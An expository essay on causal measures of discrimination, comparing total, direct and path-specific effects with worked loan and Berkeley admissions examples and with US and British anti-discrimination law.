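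The proof uses two models, each with a protected attribute C (coded -1 or 1), a true outcome Y, and two features, X1 and X2.

- In the first model, C influences X1, and X1 influences Y. X2 is just X1 minus C. The best predictor of Y uses X1 alone.
- In the second model, C influences Y, and Y influences X2. X1 is just C plus X2. The best predictor adds C to X2, which gives the same number as X1.

Kilbertus and colleagues choose the probabilities so that the attribute, the outcome, both features and the prediction have the same joint distribution in both models. If X1 is resolving, the predictor is free of unresolved discrimination in the first model but not in the second. A criterion that depends only on the joint distribution must give the same result for both models, so its result is wrong for one of them.

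One objection to this pair of models is that the two graphs can share a distribution only if faithfulness fails. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that observational data can reveal unresolved discrimination under established conditions, but they reply that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. The example with equal treatment in two regions makes a stronger case for the total effect, because its two graphs fit the same table without violating faithfulness.

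The theorem concerns data alone. Data combined with a causal assumption can settle the question, as in the equality proof. Kilbertus and colleagues want researchers to argue about such assumptions instead of searching for a single correct statistical criterion.

### Does group membership have causes?

The observed gap can be used in place of the interventional difference if nothing that influences group membership, C, also influences the decision, except through C.

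Fawkes and colleagues explain how strong this assumption is. If C has no parents and the background factors are independent, then members of one group, had they belonged to the other, would on average look like the people who actually belong to it. Statisticians call this ignorability, and a randomised trial produces it by design. Birth sex across a whole country's population comes close to satisfying it, since a child's sex is nearly random, but they treat even this as an approximation. They consider the assumption much less reasonable for race. Children get their race from their parents, who also pass on wealth, neighbourhoods and schooling.

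Even for sex, the assumption can fail because of how people enter a data set. Suppose half of men and half of women have a high aptitude for law. All the men apply to a law school, but discouragement keeps women with low aptitude from applying. The school admits 80% of applicants with high aptitude and 20% of the others, regardless of sex. It therefore admits 50% of the men and 80% of the women who apply. The observed gap among applicants is -0.3, although sex affects neither aptitude nor how the school treats an application.

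Fawkes and colleagues make this criticism of a data set on American law students that Kusner and colleagues used. Ignorability requires that every man in the data would still have gone to college and taken the admission test if born female, and that the men's scores would then have matched those of the actual women. Almost nobody would believe this of the 1950s. Fawkes and colleagues also argue that if a model with independent background factors fits the whole population, and faithfulness holds, then usually no such model will fit the selected population. Loan files have the same weakness, because people who expect a refusal may never apply.

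Researchers who doubt the assumption can adjust for recorded confounders or calculate bounds, but both require causal assumptions of their own.

### Uses of the observational measures

An observed gap can still be evidence about causes if confounding is implausible. *Counterfactual Fairness* and later work connect observed gaps to causes in one direction. For example, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of university admissions without confounding, so a clear gap refutes counterfactual fairness in that model. But a decision-maker can show no gap and still be counterfactually unfair, like the bank that ranks applicants within their own group.

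For other purposes, the choice of measure depends on which outcomes are recorded and how reliable the records are. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend statistical parity when the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy. Arrests are an example, because police patrol some minority neighbourhoods more heavily and so record more of the crime there. Equalized odds makes more sense when someone can check the true outcome, as with a disease. Checking is harder for a lender, which never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

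Each measure has weaknesses. An employer can achieve statistical parity by choosing carefully among men and at random among women, and then point to the women's poor results. Equalized odds can preserve an existing inequality. In another example from Makhlouf and colleagues, 16 of 20 men are qualified for a job but only 2 of 20 women are. An employer that makes nine offers while satisfying equalized odds gives eight to men and one to a woman. The result for gaps within strata depends on which attributes count as legitimate, a choice that Makhlouf and colleagues would leave to legal or subject experts.

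Sometimes the difference in outcomes is itself the concern. In the example with equal treatment in two regions, the minority gets 120 fewer loans than the majority whether region influences group or group influences region. A regulator concerned with access to credit can act on that figure without knowing which is true.

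## Total effects, direct effects and the word "direct"

Even a perfect estimate of the interventional difference may not measure direct discrimination. The difference is a total effect, so it includes any effect that group membership has on a decision through income, address or schooling. Direct discrimination seems narrower. A bank that rejects Mara because of her religion treats her differently from a bank that rejects everyone with a low income.

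In the 2018 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that every causal effect of C on L is discriminatory, because the total effect is the easiest to interpret and estimate. They leave other definitions for later work. The simplification was deliberate, since *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) had used "direct discrimination" only for the effect of the single arrow from C to L. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also lists total effect and direct discrimination as separate notions.

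### The loan graph with postcode and income

Zhang and Wu derive the interventional difference and then criticise it for treating all three paths in their loan graph as discriminatory: the direct path, the path through postcode and the path through income. They think a bank can justify the path through income.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose everyone starts with a 0.2 chance of a loan. The bank adds 0.1 for belonging to the majority, 0.2 for living in a favoured postcode and 0.3 for a high income. Favoured postcodes are home to 75% of the majority and 25% of the minority, and 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority have high incomes. The bank then lends to 63% of the majority and 37% of the minority, so the total effect is 0.26. It has three parts:

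- race → loan: 0.1
- race → postcode → loan: 0.2 × (0.75 - 0.25) = 0.1
- race → income → loan: 0.3 × (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.06

Less than half of the total effect is direct. If the bank stopped considering race and changed nothing else, the interventional difference would fall only to 0.16.

Zhang and Wu conclude that the total effect correctly measures direct discrimination if the direct path is the only causal path from C to L. It measures indirect discrimination if every causal path runs through an attribute, such as postcode, that the bank cannot justify using. They say it measures neither in other cases. The total effect could still equal the direct effect if two indirect paths happened to cancel, but nobody could tell this from the total effect alone.

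Few real decisions meet the condition for direct discrimination, because race and sex influence schooling, work history and income almost everywhere, and lenders and employers consider all three.

### Holding everything else the same

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, quotes an American appeals court's test for employment discrimination, which asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". Because of that last clause, the court's test holds Mara's income fixed, whereas the "but for" comparison behind the interventional difference lets her income rise when she joins the majority.

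There are two ways to keep income the same. One is to set it to a chosen value z for everybody and then change the group. This gives the controlled direct effect:

CDE(z) = E[L_{c+,z}(u) - L_{c-,z}(u)]

Here L_{c+,z}(u) is the label that the person with context u would get if we set the group to c+ and income to z. The controlled direct effect can differ for each z. At the small bank with six contexts, applicants need a high income to get a loan, and minority applicants also need a good interview (u_L = 1). If we give everyone a high income, the bank lends to all of them when we set their group to majority and to half of them when we set it to minority, so the controlled direct effect is 1/2. If we give everyone a low income, the bank lends to nobody, and the effect is 0.

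The other way is to let each person keep the income they would have had in their original group. This gives the natural direct effect, which from c- to c+ is:

NDE = E[L_{c+,Z_{c-}}(u) - L_{c-}(u)]

The subscript Z_{c-} means that income takes the value it would have under do(c-), while the equation for the loan uses c+. The quantity is the change in the lending rate that would result if the bank treated minority applications as if they came from the majority. Pearl regards this as a literal translation of the court's test.

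The natural and controlled direct effects can differ for the same person. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug helps this patient only when combined with aspirin. The small bank's applicant in context 3 is similar. This applicant interviews badly and would have a low income as a minority member. Being treated as a majority member would not help if the income stayed that low, so the natural direct effect is 0. If the income were set to high, the decision would depend entirely on group, so the controlled direct effect at that income is 1.

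The natural indirect effect reverses the roles. The bank goes on treating applicants as minority members, but their incomes change to what they would have been in the majority:

NIE = E[L_{c-,Z_{c+}}(u) - L_{c-}(u)]

Makhlouf and colleagues object that, with several mediators, a single indirect effect mixes fair and unfair influences. In their hiring example, gender affects both education, which an employer can fairly consider, and hobbies, which it cannot. A path-specific effect separates these influences. We choose a set of causal paths, change c- to c+ along those paths only, and leave every other path at c-. The result is the natural direct effect if the set contains only the arrow C → L, and the total effect if it contains every causal path.

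### Formulas for the loan graph

In a Markovian model where C has no parent, the effect of the direct path can be calculated from ordinary records. With income as the only mediator, the formula is:

direct effect = Σ_z [P(l+|c+, z) - P(l+|c-, z)] P(z|c-)

It compares the two groups' lending rates at each income and weights each comparison by how common that income is in the minority. For Zhang and Wu's graph, with q for postcode and i for income, it becomes:

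direct effect = Σ_{q,i} [P(l+|c+, q, i) - P(l+|c-, q, i)] P(q|c-) P(i|c-)

The effect through postcode keeps the bank's treatment of the minority and changes only the distribution of postcodes:

effect through postcode = Σ_{q,i} P(l+|c-, q, i) [P(q|c+) - P(q|c-)] P(i|c-)

The second of these is less dependable. Zhang and Wu's graph has no arrow from income to postcode, although income affects where people can live. If we add that arrow, income lies on two paths that the analyst wants to separate: race → income → postcode → loan, which runs through the suspect attribute, and race → income → loan, which the bank can justify. To isolate the effect through postcode, we would have to set an applicant's address according to the income they would have had in the majority, while the bank considered the income they would have had in the minority. We never observe both incomes for the same person,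 so even unlimited data would not determine this effect.

Researchers call a variable in income's position a "recanting witness". The direct arrow has no intermediate variable, so it cannot have a recanting witness. Zhang and colleagues show that in a Markovian model the direct effect can always be computed, but the effect through suspect attributes sometimes cannot.

### Why the parts do not add up

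The three parts add up to the total in the postcode example because the bank simply adds points for each attribute, but they don't add up at the small bank. The table gives the decision in each context when we change the bank's treatment, the applicant's income, or both, from what they would be for a minority member to what they would be for a majority one.

| Context | Neither changes: L_{c-}(u) | Only treatment changes | Only income changes | Both change: L_{c+}(u) |
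|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lending rate | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The total effect is 2/3 - 1/6 = 1/2. The natural direct effect is 1/3 - 1/6 = 1/6, and the natural indirect effect is also 1/6. These two effects sum to 1/3, which is 1/6 less than the total effect.

Context 3 accounts for the missing sixth. The applicant in that context needs both a higher income and the majority's easier treatment, so neither change has an effect alone. The same thing happens whenever the effect of group on the decision depends on the mediator's value.

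In Plečko and Bareinboim's decomposition, the total effect always equals the natural direct effect from c- to c+ minus the natural indirect effect from c+ back to c-. At the small bank, the majority's lending rate is 2/3. Giving the majority the minority's incomes while still treating them as the majority lowers the rate to 1/3, so the reverse indirect effect is -1/3. The natural direct effect is 1/6, so the total effect is 1/6 - (-1/3) = 1/2.

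This puts context 3 in the indirect part. One could also measure the direct effect in the other direction, starting from the majority and taking away its treatment while keeping its incomes. The lending rate would again fall from 2/3 to 1/3, so the direct effect would have a size of 1/3 rather than 1/6. Both figures are correct, but they start from different groups, so a statement such as "a third of the disparity is direct" needs to specify the starting group.

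### Total and direct effects with opposite signs

A total effect can have the opposite sign from the direct effect. Pearl cites the classic example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill could raise the risk directly while lowering it indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis.

For a version with numbers, suppose a university has an easy department and a hard one. The easy department admits 60% of men and 70% of women, and the hard one admits 20% of men and 30% of women. Men mostly apply to the easy department (75% of them), while only 25% of women do. With men as c+ and women as c-, the admission rates are:

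- men: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5
- women: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4

If sex has no causes in the model, the total effect is 0.1 in favour of men. But both departments prefer women by 10 percentage points, so the direct effect is 0.1 in favour of women. The indirect effect through choice of department is 0.2 in favour of men, which outweighs the direct effect. Someone who mistook the interventional difference for direct discrimination would accuse the university of favouring men, and the admissions staff might respond by favouring women even more.

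### The Berkeley admissions

The example is a tidier version of a real case. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The figures for the six largest departments come from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*

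| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while over 90% of the women applied to the other four departments. According to the University of Pennsylvania, the departments would have admitted 39% of men and 43% of women if both sexes had applied in the same proportions as the 4,526 applicants combined.

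That calculation uses the departments chosen by all applicants. The natural direct effect uses those chosen by one sex, and here its size depends on which sex. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, about 30% of women would have been admitted, the same as the actual share. If each had admitted men at its rate for women, about 51.5% of men would have been admitted instead of 44.5%. The direct effect is close to zero for women and about 7 percentage points for men.

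Department A explains most of the discrepancy. It had by far the largest gap in favour of women, but few women applied there, so this gap has little effect on an average over women.

Zhang and colleagues propose calculating the direct effect from both starting points and reporting discrimination if either result exceeds a threshold. At 0.05, one of their example thresholds, these six departments would count as discriminating against men. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, complain that the reference value in path-specific measures is arbitrary, and the Berkeley case illustrates this well.

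These figures are causal effects only under the usual assumptions. The comparison within departments would be misleading if an unrecorded factor, such as preparation in mathematics, affected both which department people chose and whether it admitted them. The 15-point gap is a total effect only if the men and women who applied were otherwise comparable before sex had any influence, which is doubtful because they chose to apply.

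Still, the department column contains information that the gap alone does not. Plečko and Bareinboim construct two admissions models with a total effect of 0.14. In one, men apply to science departments more often, science departments admit more people, and sex plays no part in the decision. In the other, department makes no difference and the university adds 14 percentage points to men's chances of admission. The two models have the same interventional difference, although a lawyer would see them as opposite cases.

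### A rule that ignores group

Suppose the small bank drops the extra requirement for minority applicants and lends to everyone with a high income. The new rule is blind because it doesn't use group membership, so its direct effect is 0. But two thirds of applicants would have high incomes if all were majority members, compared with one third if all were minority members, so the interventional difference is 1/3. If the 2018 assumption is right, the bank is still discriminating heavily.

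The bank could also have become blind by requiring a good interview from everyone. The lending rates under the two interventions would then be 1/3 and 1/6, and the interventional difference would be only 1/6. This reform is better by the total effect, but it helps no minority applicant and takes loans away from some majority applicants. The first reform doubles the minority's lending rate without changing the majority's loans.

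The blind rule also illustrates a lemma by Plečko and Bareinboim. They call a measure "admissible" for a type of influence if it is always 0 when that influence is absent, so a non-zero value proves that the influence is present. The total effect is not admissible for direct influence, because the blind rule has a total effect of 1/3 and no direct influence. It is not admissible for indirect influence either, because a bank that looked only at group would have a large total effect without any mediator. A non-zero interventional difference therefore shows that group affects the decision, but not whether the influence is direct or indirect.

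The total effect can be 0 even when there are both direct and indirect effects, because a direct disadvantage and an indirect advantage can cancel out. This happened for the minority that faced stricter treatment but lived mostly in a lenient region.

The natural direct effect is admissible for direct influence, so a non-zero value shows that the decision depends on group directly, but a value of 0 does not rule this out. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a start-up where being a woman lowers the chance of a job by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and being a man lowers it by 20 points among older ones. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the average direct effect is 0, although the company uses gender in every decision. They recommend averaging over narrower groups, which would reveal the opposing effects.

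### Resolving variables and proxies

Whether the blind rule is acceptable depends on whether one thinks income should affect the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues use two labels to make such judgements explicit. A resolving variable is one whose dependence on the protected attribute people accept, and their example is department choice at Berkeley. A proxy is a variable that the attribute also influences but that should not affect the decision, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home.

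Kilbertus and colleagues describe two default views of the paths from the attribute to the decision. On the sceptical view, every path is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. In Zhang and Wu's loan graph, the two views can agree about income, which is resolving, and postcode, which is a proxy, but they differ on any variable that nobody has labelled. If the bank also considered where applicants went to school, a sceptic would object until someone justified it, while a benevolent analyst would accept it until someone labelled it a proxy.

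The 2018 assumption is the sceptical view with no resolving variables. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this special case as a causal counterpart of demographic parity. The position is coherent but demanding. A bank that follows it could lend more to people who earn more only if it showed that group membership has no influence on earnings, or offset that influence somewhere else.

More recent work still sorts paths into permitted and forbidden ones. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, consider statistical parity too restrictive when a protected attribute affects variables that a business needs. Their method removes the attribute's influence along forbidden paths and tries to preserve it along permitted ones.

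Grabowicz and colleagues warn that once an analyst has declared a path fair, nothing limits how much influence can flow through it. A bank with a permitted reason to use postcodes could give them far more weight than their ability to predict repayment justifies, and a path-specific measure would still count the entire effect as fair.

### The case for the total effect

The first of the total effect's three advantages is that it is easy to estimate. Pearl, who did much to define direct effects, agrees that the total effect is the easiest to interpret, define and estimate. If nothing confounds group and decision, those two columns of the bank's files are enough. Estimating the direct effect also requires a column for every mediator and the assumption that no hidden factor affects both a mediator and the decision. An experiment does not remove the difficulty, because the natural direct effect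 depends on what income the same person would have had in the other group, and nobody can observe the same person in both groups.

This advantage is small in the setting of the 2018 paper, because Zhang and colleagues assume a Markovian model, and they had already shown that the direct effect can be computed in such a model too. The advantage is larger outside that setting, but it does not justify calling the total effect "direct". A bank that cannot estimate its direct effect can report the total effect and label it as such.

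The second advantage is that the total effect does not depend on which mediators the analyst includes. Pearl defines a direct effect as one that no other variable *in the model* mediates, so adding or removing variables can change it. If we leave income out of the small bank's model, the arrow from group to loan also includes the effect through income, and the "direct" effect rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Adding a variable can instead lower the direct effect. Suppose a loan officer dislikes a religious minority and recognises its members by their surnames. If the model includes surname, group affects the loan only through surname, so the direct effect is 0.

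This is a serious objection to treating "direct" as a property that one can read off a graph, but it seems less serious for a particular dispute. The court's phrase "everything else" presumably refers to qualifications and other things an employer might legitimately weigh, not to the clues by which the employer identifies someone's race. An analyst can therefore hold income fixed and let surname vary with group, which gives a path-specific effect along the direct arrow and the path through surname. This choice relies on a judgement about surnames, and it leaves open whether the law counts a close proxy as direct discrimination. The total effect avoids the judgement by including every path, even those that everyone would accept as legitimate.

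The third argument is moral. Holding a mediator fixed treats it as a neutral fact about the applicant, when it may be the result of earlier discrimination. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, give the example of criminal records. If the police discriminate, equally qualified job applicants will have different records, and an employer with a race-neutral rule about records will hire them at different rates. The direct effect of race on hiring is 0, so reporting only that effect would leave out the harm that police discrimination does to applicants' job prospects.

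In a later version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues (2024) measured how much discrimination a direct effect can leave out. They sent fictitious applications to American car-industry employers and varied the names to suggest a white or a Black applicant. Among applicants without experience, those with white-sounding names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a reply. The gap was 4 points among applicants with one previous job, and that job raised the reply rate by 10 points overall. Employers hiring experienced workers thus discriminate less themselves, but they reward experience that other employers have denied to Black applicants. After estimating how often replies turn into jobs, they attributed about half of the total discrimination in second jobs to discrimination in first jobs.

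In their other experiment, a language model wrote letters of recommendation for identical résumés with men's or women's names, and its wording differed by gender. Hiring managers then assigned wages 21% higher to men with letters written for men than to women with letters written for women. When the women had the men's letters, the gap shrank to an insignificant level, so almost all of the disadvantage came through the mediator, the letters.

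These are strong reasons to measure more than the direct effect, but they do not quite support the interventional difference. Bohren and colleagues define total discrimination as direct discrimination plus its consequences in other decisions, which the analyst chooses. Their measure excludes differences that arise outside the chosen system, whereas the interventional difference includes everything that C causes, whether or not anyone discriminated to produce it. Bohren and colleagues also call the narrow effect "direct" and use "systemic" for the part that reaches the decision through earlier discrimination.

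The disagreement is therefore about particular mediators. In an example about predicting reoffending, Edström and colleagues treat the number of prior offences as a legitimate input, so race may affect the prediction through it. Bohren and colleagues treat a criminal record as a standard example of how discrimination by the police affects an employer's decisions. Deciding between these views for a given city would require evidence about how its police make arrests.

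## Individual cases and the legal meaning of direct discrimination

The interventional difference would be an average over a population even if everyone agreed on which paths from group to decision count as discrimination. But a direct discrimination claim usually starts with one person, such as Mara, complaining about one decision.

### What the average conceals

Each applicant has two potential labels, so there are four types of applicant. Suppose a bank's applicants divide as follows:

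| Type | L_{c+}(u) | L_{c-}(u) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved either way | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Approved only as a majority member | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Approved only as a minority member | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Never approved | 0 | 0 | 30% |

The bank would approve 50% of applicants if all of them belonged to the majority, and 50% if all belonged to the minority. The interventional difference is therefore 0, although group membership determines the outcome for 40% of applicants. This could happen if the bank favoured the majority for business loans and the minority for home loans.

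The two approval rates limit the shares of the four types but do not determine them. Let p+ be P(l+|do(c+)) and p- be P(l+|do(c-)). Let a be the share of people approved either way, b the share approved only as majority members, and d the share approved only as minority members.

1. The bank approves a + b under do(c+) and a + d under do(c-), so p+ - p- = b - d.
2. Since d cannot be negative, b is at least p+ - p-. It cannot be negative either, so b is at least max(0, p+ - p-).
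3. The bank approves everyone in b under do(c+), so b is at most p+. It refuses all of them under do(c-), so b is also at most 1 - p-. The upper limit is therefore min(p+, 1 - p-).

The share of people whose decision depends on group is b + d, which equals 2b - (p+ - p-). If both rates are 0.5, b can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so group could decide the outcome for any share of people, from none to all. At Mara's bank, where the rates are 0.6 and 0.4, b lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so group decides the outcome for at least 20% of applicants and possibly for all of them.

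The true share at Mara's bank is 20%, because its invented equations never give anyone a better result as a minority member. So d is 0, and b equals the interventional difference. Researchers call the assumption that d is 0 monotonicity. It seems plausible for a lender that dislikes the minority, but less so for one that also runs a scheme to attract minority customers, and no one can confirm it from loan files.

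Recorded attributes can narrow the limits without that assumption. Suppose half the applicants are over forty, and both interventional rates are 0.9 for them and 0.1 for the rest. Both overall rates are still 0.5, but b is now at most 0.1 in each age band, so the outcome depends on group membership for at most 20% of applicants.

The same limits apply to refusals. If nothing confounds group and decision, the fraction of refused minority applicants who would have got a loan as majority members is b / (1 - p-). At Mara's bank this is between one third and 1. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than false, and the two approval rates can't settle that because the fraction could be above or below one half. With rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the fraction would be at least two thirds, but it would still describe refused minority applicants in general, and Mara might not be typical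 of them.

### Asking about one applicant

Counterfactual fairness requires that each person's decision would have been the same in the other group, so a bank with the four types above would fail it despite an interventional difference of 0. In a Markovian model, the graph and the bank's records are enough to calculate the two approval rates, but determining whether one person's decision would have changed also requires the equations and some way to infer that person's background factors.

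Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe the standard calculation, which has three steps. For Mara, it goes like this:

1. Abduction: we infer her background from her file. She is a minority applicant with a low income whom the bank refused, so u_Z is at most 60 and u_L is at most 80.
2. Action: we replace the equation for group with c = c+.
3. Prediction: we run the equations again. There is a one-third chance that u_Z is above 40, which would give her a high income, and then a three-quarters chance that u_L is above the 20 she would need. Otherwise her income stays low, and there is a one-eighth chance that u_L is above 70. Her overall chance of a loan is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3.

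Even someone who knew the bank's equations exactly would therefore put Mara's chance of getting a loan as a majority member at only one in three. She would actually have got the loan, because both of her scores are 50, but no file contains those scores.

Alvarez and Ruggieri remove some of this uncertainty by assuming that each attribute equals a function of its causes plus a background term, which they can then find by subtraction. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. According to their causal model, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 if she were a man. They compare the bank's decisions on women like her with its decisions on men similar to this male version of her. An older method, situation testing, would compare her with men who earn about 35,000.

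Alvarez and Ruggieri's method finds more cases of possible discrimination than situation testing does, as expected when the men in the comparison earn more. Whether the extra cases are discrimination depends on whether a bank is allowed to consider salary. They also accept that there is no ground truth for the causal model, which only describes an agreed view of the problem.

A test for discrimination can also use a person's chances instead of the decision itself. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* proposes that a process discriminates against someone only if their probability of the same treatment would change in a nearby world where they belonged to a different group. Suppose a bank tosses a coin for each applicant. Heads means a loan for majority members and a refusal for minority members, and tails means the reverse. Every decision depends on group, which is the worst case the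 bounds allow, but everyone has a one-half chance of a loan in either group, so by this condition the bank does not discriminate.

### The "but for" test in American law

American law applies the "but for" test to individuals. In the US Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), three employees alleged that their employers had dismissed them for being gay or transgender. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to dismiss someone because of sex, and the Court held that it covers such dismissals. The Court described the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes. If a collision happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn, each driver's action is a but-for cause. An employer therefore cannot avoid liability just by pointing to another factor that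 contributed to a dismissal.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, see the same causal idea in this passage as in formal fairness criteria. Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, had already formalized disparate treatment by comparing a female complainant's probability of a bad outcome with what it would be if she were a man. They deliberately leave out motives and legal exceptions.

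The meaning of "one thing" is not always obvious. If we change a gay man's sex but keep his attraction to men, the result is a woman whom the employer would not have dismissed. If we instead keep the fact that he is gay, the result is a lesbian, whom the employer would have dismissed too. The Court compared him with a woman attracted to men, because it asked whether the employer would have objected to the same traits in someone of a different sex. A modeller must also choose which of these traits to hold fixed before using a causal model to answer the question.

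The official summary of *Bostock*, prepared by the Court's reporter and not part of the opinion, describes two earlier cases in which an employer broke the law even though it treated women as a group no worse than men. One company refused to hire women with young children, although it favoured women over men in general. An average over all its applicants could even have suggested discrimination against men. Another employer made women pay more into their pensions because women tend to live longer, which was even-handed between the sexes as groups.

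Since 1991, US employees have also been able to win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor". The Supreme Court notes that an employer can then sometimes be liable even if sex was not a but-for cause. Suppose a manager counts an applicant's sex against her but would have rejected her anyway because she lacks a licence. Both of her potential labels are 0, so she adds nothing to the interventional difference.

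### Section 13 of the Equality Act

In Britain, section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010* defines direct discrimination. One person discriminates against another if, because of a protected characteristic, they treat that person less favourably than they treat or would treat others. The words "would treat" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person when no real one is available.

The decision-maker can justify different treatment by age as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but there is almost no such defence for the other characteristics. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the judge Lady Hale, who wrote that even where the motives are benign, "the law admits of no defence". *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) stresses that intention is irrelevant too. According to *Algorithmic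 discrimination* (Kelly-Lyth, 2025), American disparate treatment is narrower because it requires either intention or an explicit classification.

| | Title VII, disparate treatment | Equality Act, section 13 | Interventional difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose case? | One worker or applicant | One person | Average over a population |
| What happened? | Dismissal, refusal to hire or other worse treatment | Less favourable treatment | An unfavourable label |
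| Compared with what? | The outcome if the person's sex, race or religion were different | A real or hypothetical comparator | The same people under the other intervention |
| Is intention needed? | Yes, or an explicit classification | No | No |
| Is there a justification defence? | Very narrow | Very narrow, except for age | Not part of the measure |
| What follows? | Liability | Liability | At most, evidence |

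A label of 1 or 0 omits much of what counts as treatment. A bank could approve both groups equally often but charge the minority more interest, and the interventional difference in approvals would be 0.

The official notes on section 13 also give examples in which the victim's own recorded group is the wrong variable. An employer might reject a white man with an African-sounding name because he wrongly thinks the man is black, but the records would list him as white. A Muslim shopkeeper might refuse to serve a Muslim woman because she is married to a Christian, so the relevant religion is her husband's. The notes also give an example in which the data are missing. If an employer tells Roma in a job advertisement not to apply, a Roma jobseeker who is put off leaves no application to analyse.

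A person can also have an individual effect of 1 and still lose in court. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes a British case in which a woman lost her job after a romantic relationship with her manager broke down. She argued that she would have kept her job if she had been a man. The tribunal rejected her claim because the breakdown was the reason for the dismissal, and her sex was only part of the background. British and EU courts often ask the "but for" question but have never treated it as the whole test.

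The hypothetical comparison in the law resembles a potential label. A case study of a food delivery platform, also titled *Counterfactual Fairness*, reports that an Italian court defined direct discrimination in terms close to the counterfactual definition. The platform's ranking system already protected riders from losing points over accidents at work, so the court concluded that the platform had deliberately ignored some other reasons for absence.

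Population figures fit more naturally into claims of indirect discrimination. As Kelly-Lyth (2023) explains in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, once a worker shows that an algorithm disadvantages both their group and themselves, the burden shifts to the employer to justify using it. In a direct discrimination case, a large interventional difference can be evidence that group membership affected a given refusal, but the court still has to find the reason for that refusal.

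### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

A decision-maker can discriminate directly without using the protected characteristic. In a British case from 2009, Lord Mance distinguished decisions made for "subjectively" racial reasons from decisions on "inherently" racial grounds. A subjectively discriminatory decision comes from the decision-maker's own thinking, conscious or not. An inherently discriminatory one uses a criterion so closely tied to the characteristic that the motive does not matter. The dispute is about how close that tie must be. The answer matters because a bank can try to justify indirect discrimination but can hardly ever justify direct discrimination.

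British courts require an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the protected characteristic: everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic. The classic case is *James v Eastleigh*, about a swimming pool that let people in free once they reached the statutory retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore had to pay when women of the same age did not. Everyone the rule disadvantaged was a man, although it made no difference to men of other ages.

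The legal meaning of "direct" is far from the causal one in this case. In a causal graph, sex influences whether someone has reached retirement age, which influences whether they pay. There is no arrow from sex to payment, so the direct effect is 0, yet the courts treated this as direct discrimination. The total effect includes the path through retirement age. But if 5% of visitors were aged 60 to 64, the interventional difference would be only 0.05, and the pool would pass a test with τ = 0.05.

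The Court of Justice of the European Union has been less strict about correspondence. It ruled that a workplace ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on large, conspicuous signs could be, since some religions require a head covering. The correspondence is not exact, because a ban on large signs would also affect someone wearing a large political badge. But the court has refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

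Weerts and colleagues propose two tests for algorithms. The proxy-capacity test is whether a criterion is inextricably linked to the characteristic. The proxy-use test is whether the criterion significantly influenced the person's worse outcome. Both are necessary. For example, a face-recognition model may be able to infer skin colour from photographs without using it in a way that disadvantages anyone.

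Capacity can also come from a combination of criteria. For example, having attended a school that used to admit only boys may no longer reveal a graduate's sex on its own, but it does when combined with being above a certain age.

To illustrate the capacity test, Weerts and colleagues measured how much each column of the Adult data reveals about sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. The household relationship column scored highest, at 0.271. That score is modest, but the column's "husband" and "wife" categories identify a person's sex almost perfectly, and a married person would be in the other category if their sex were different. All 23 people born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but the sample is tiny and there is no such counterfactual link between race and birthplace.

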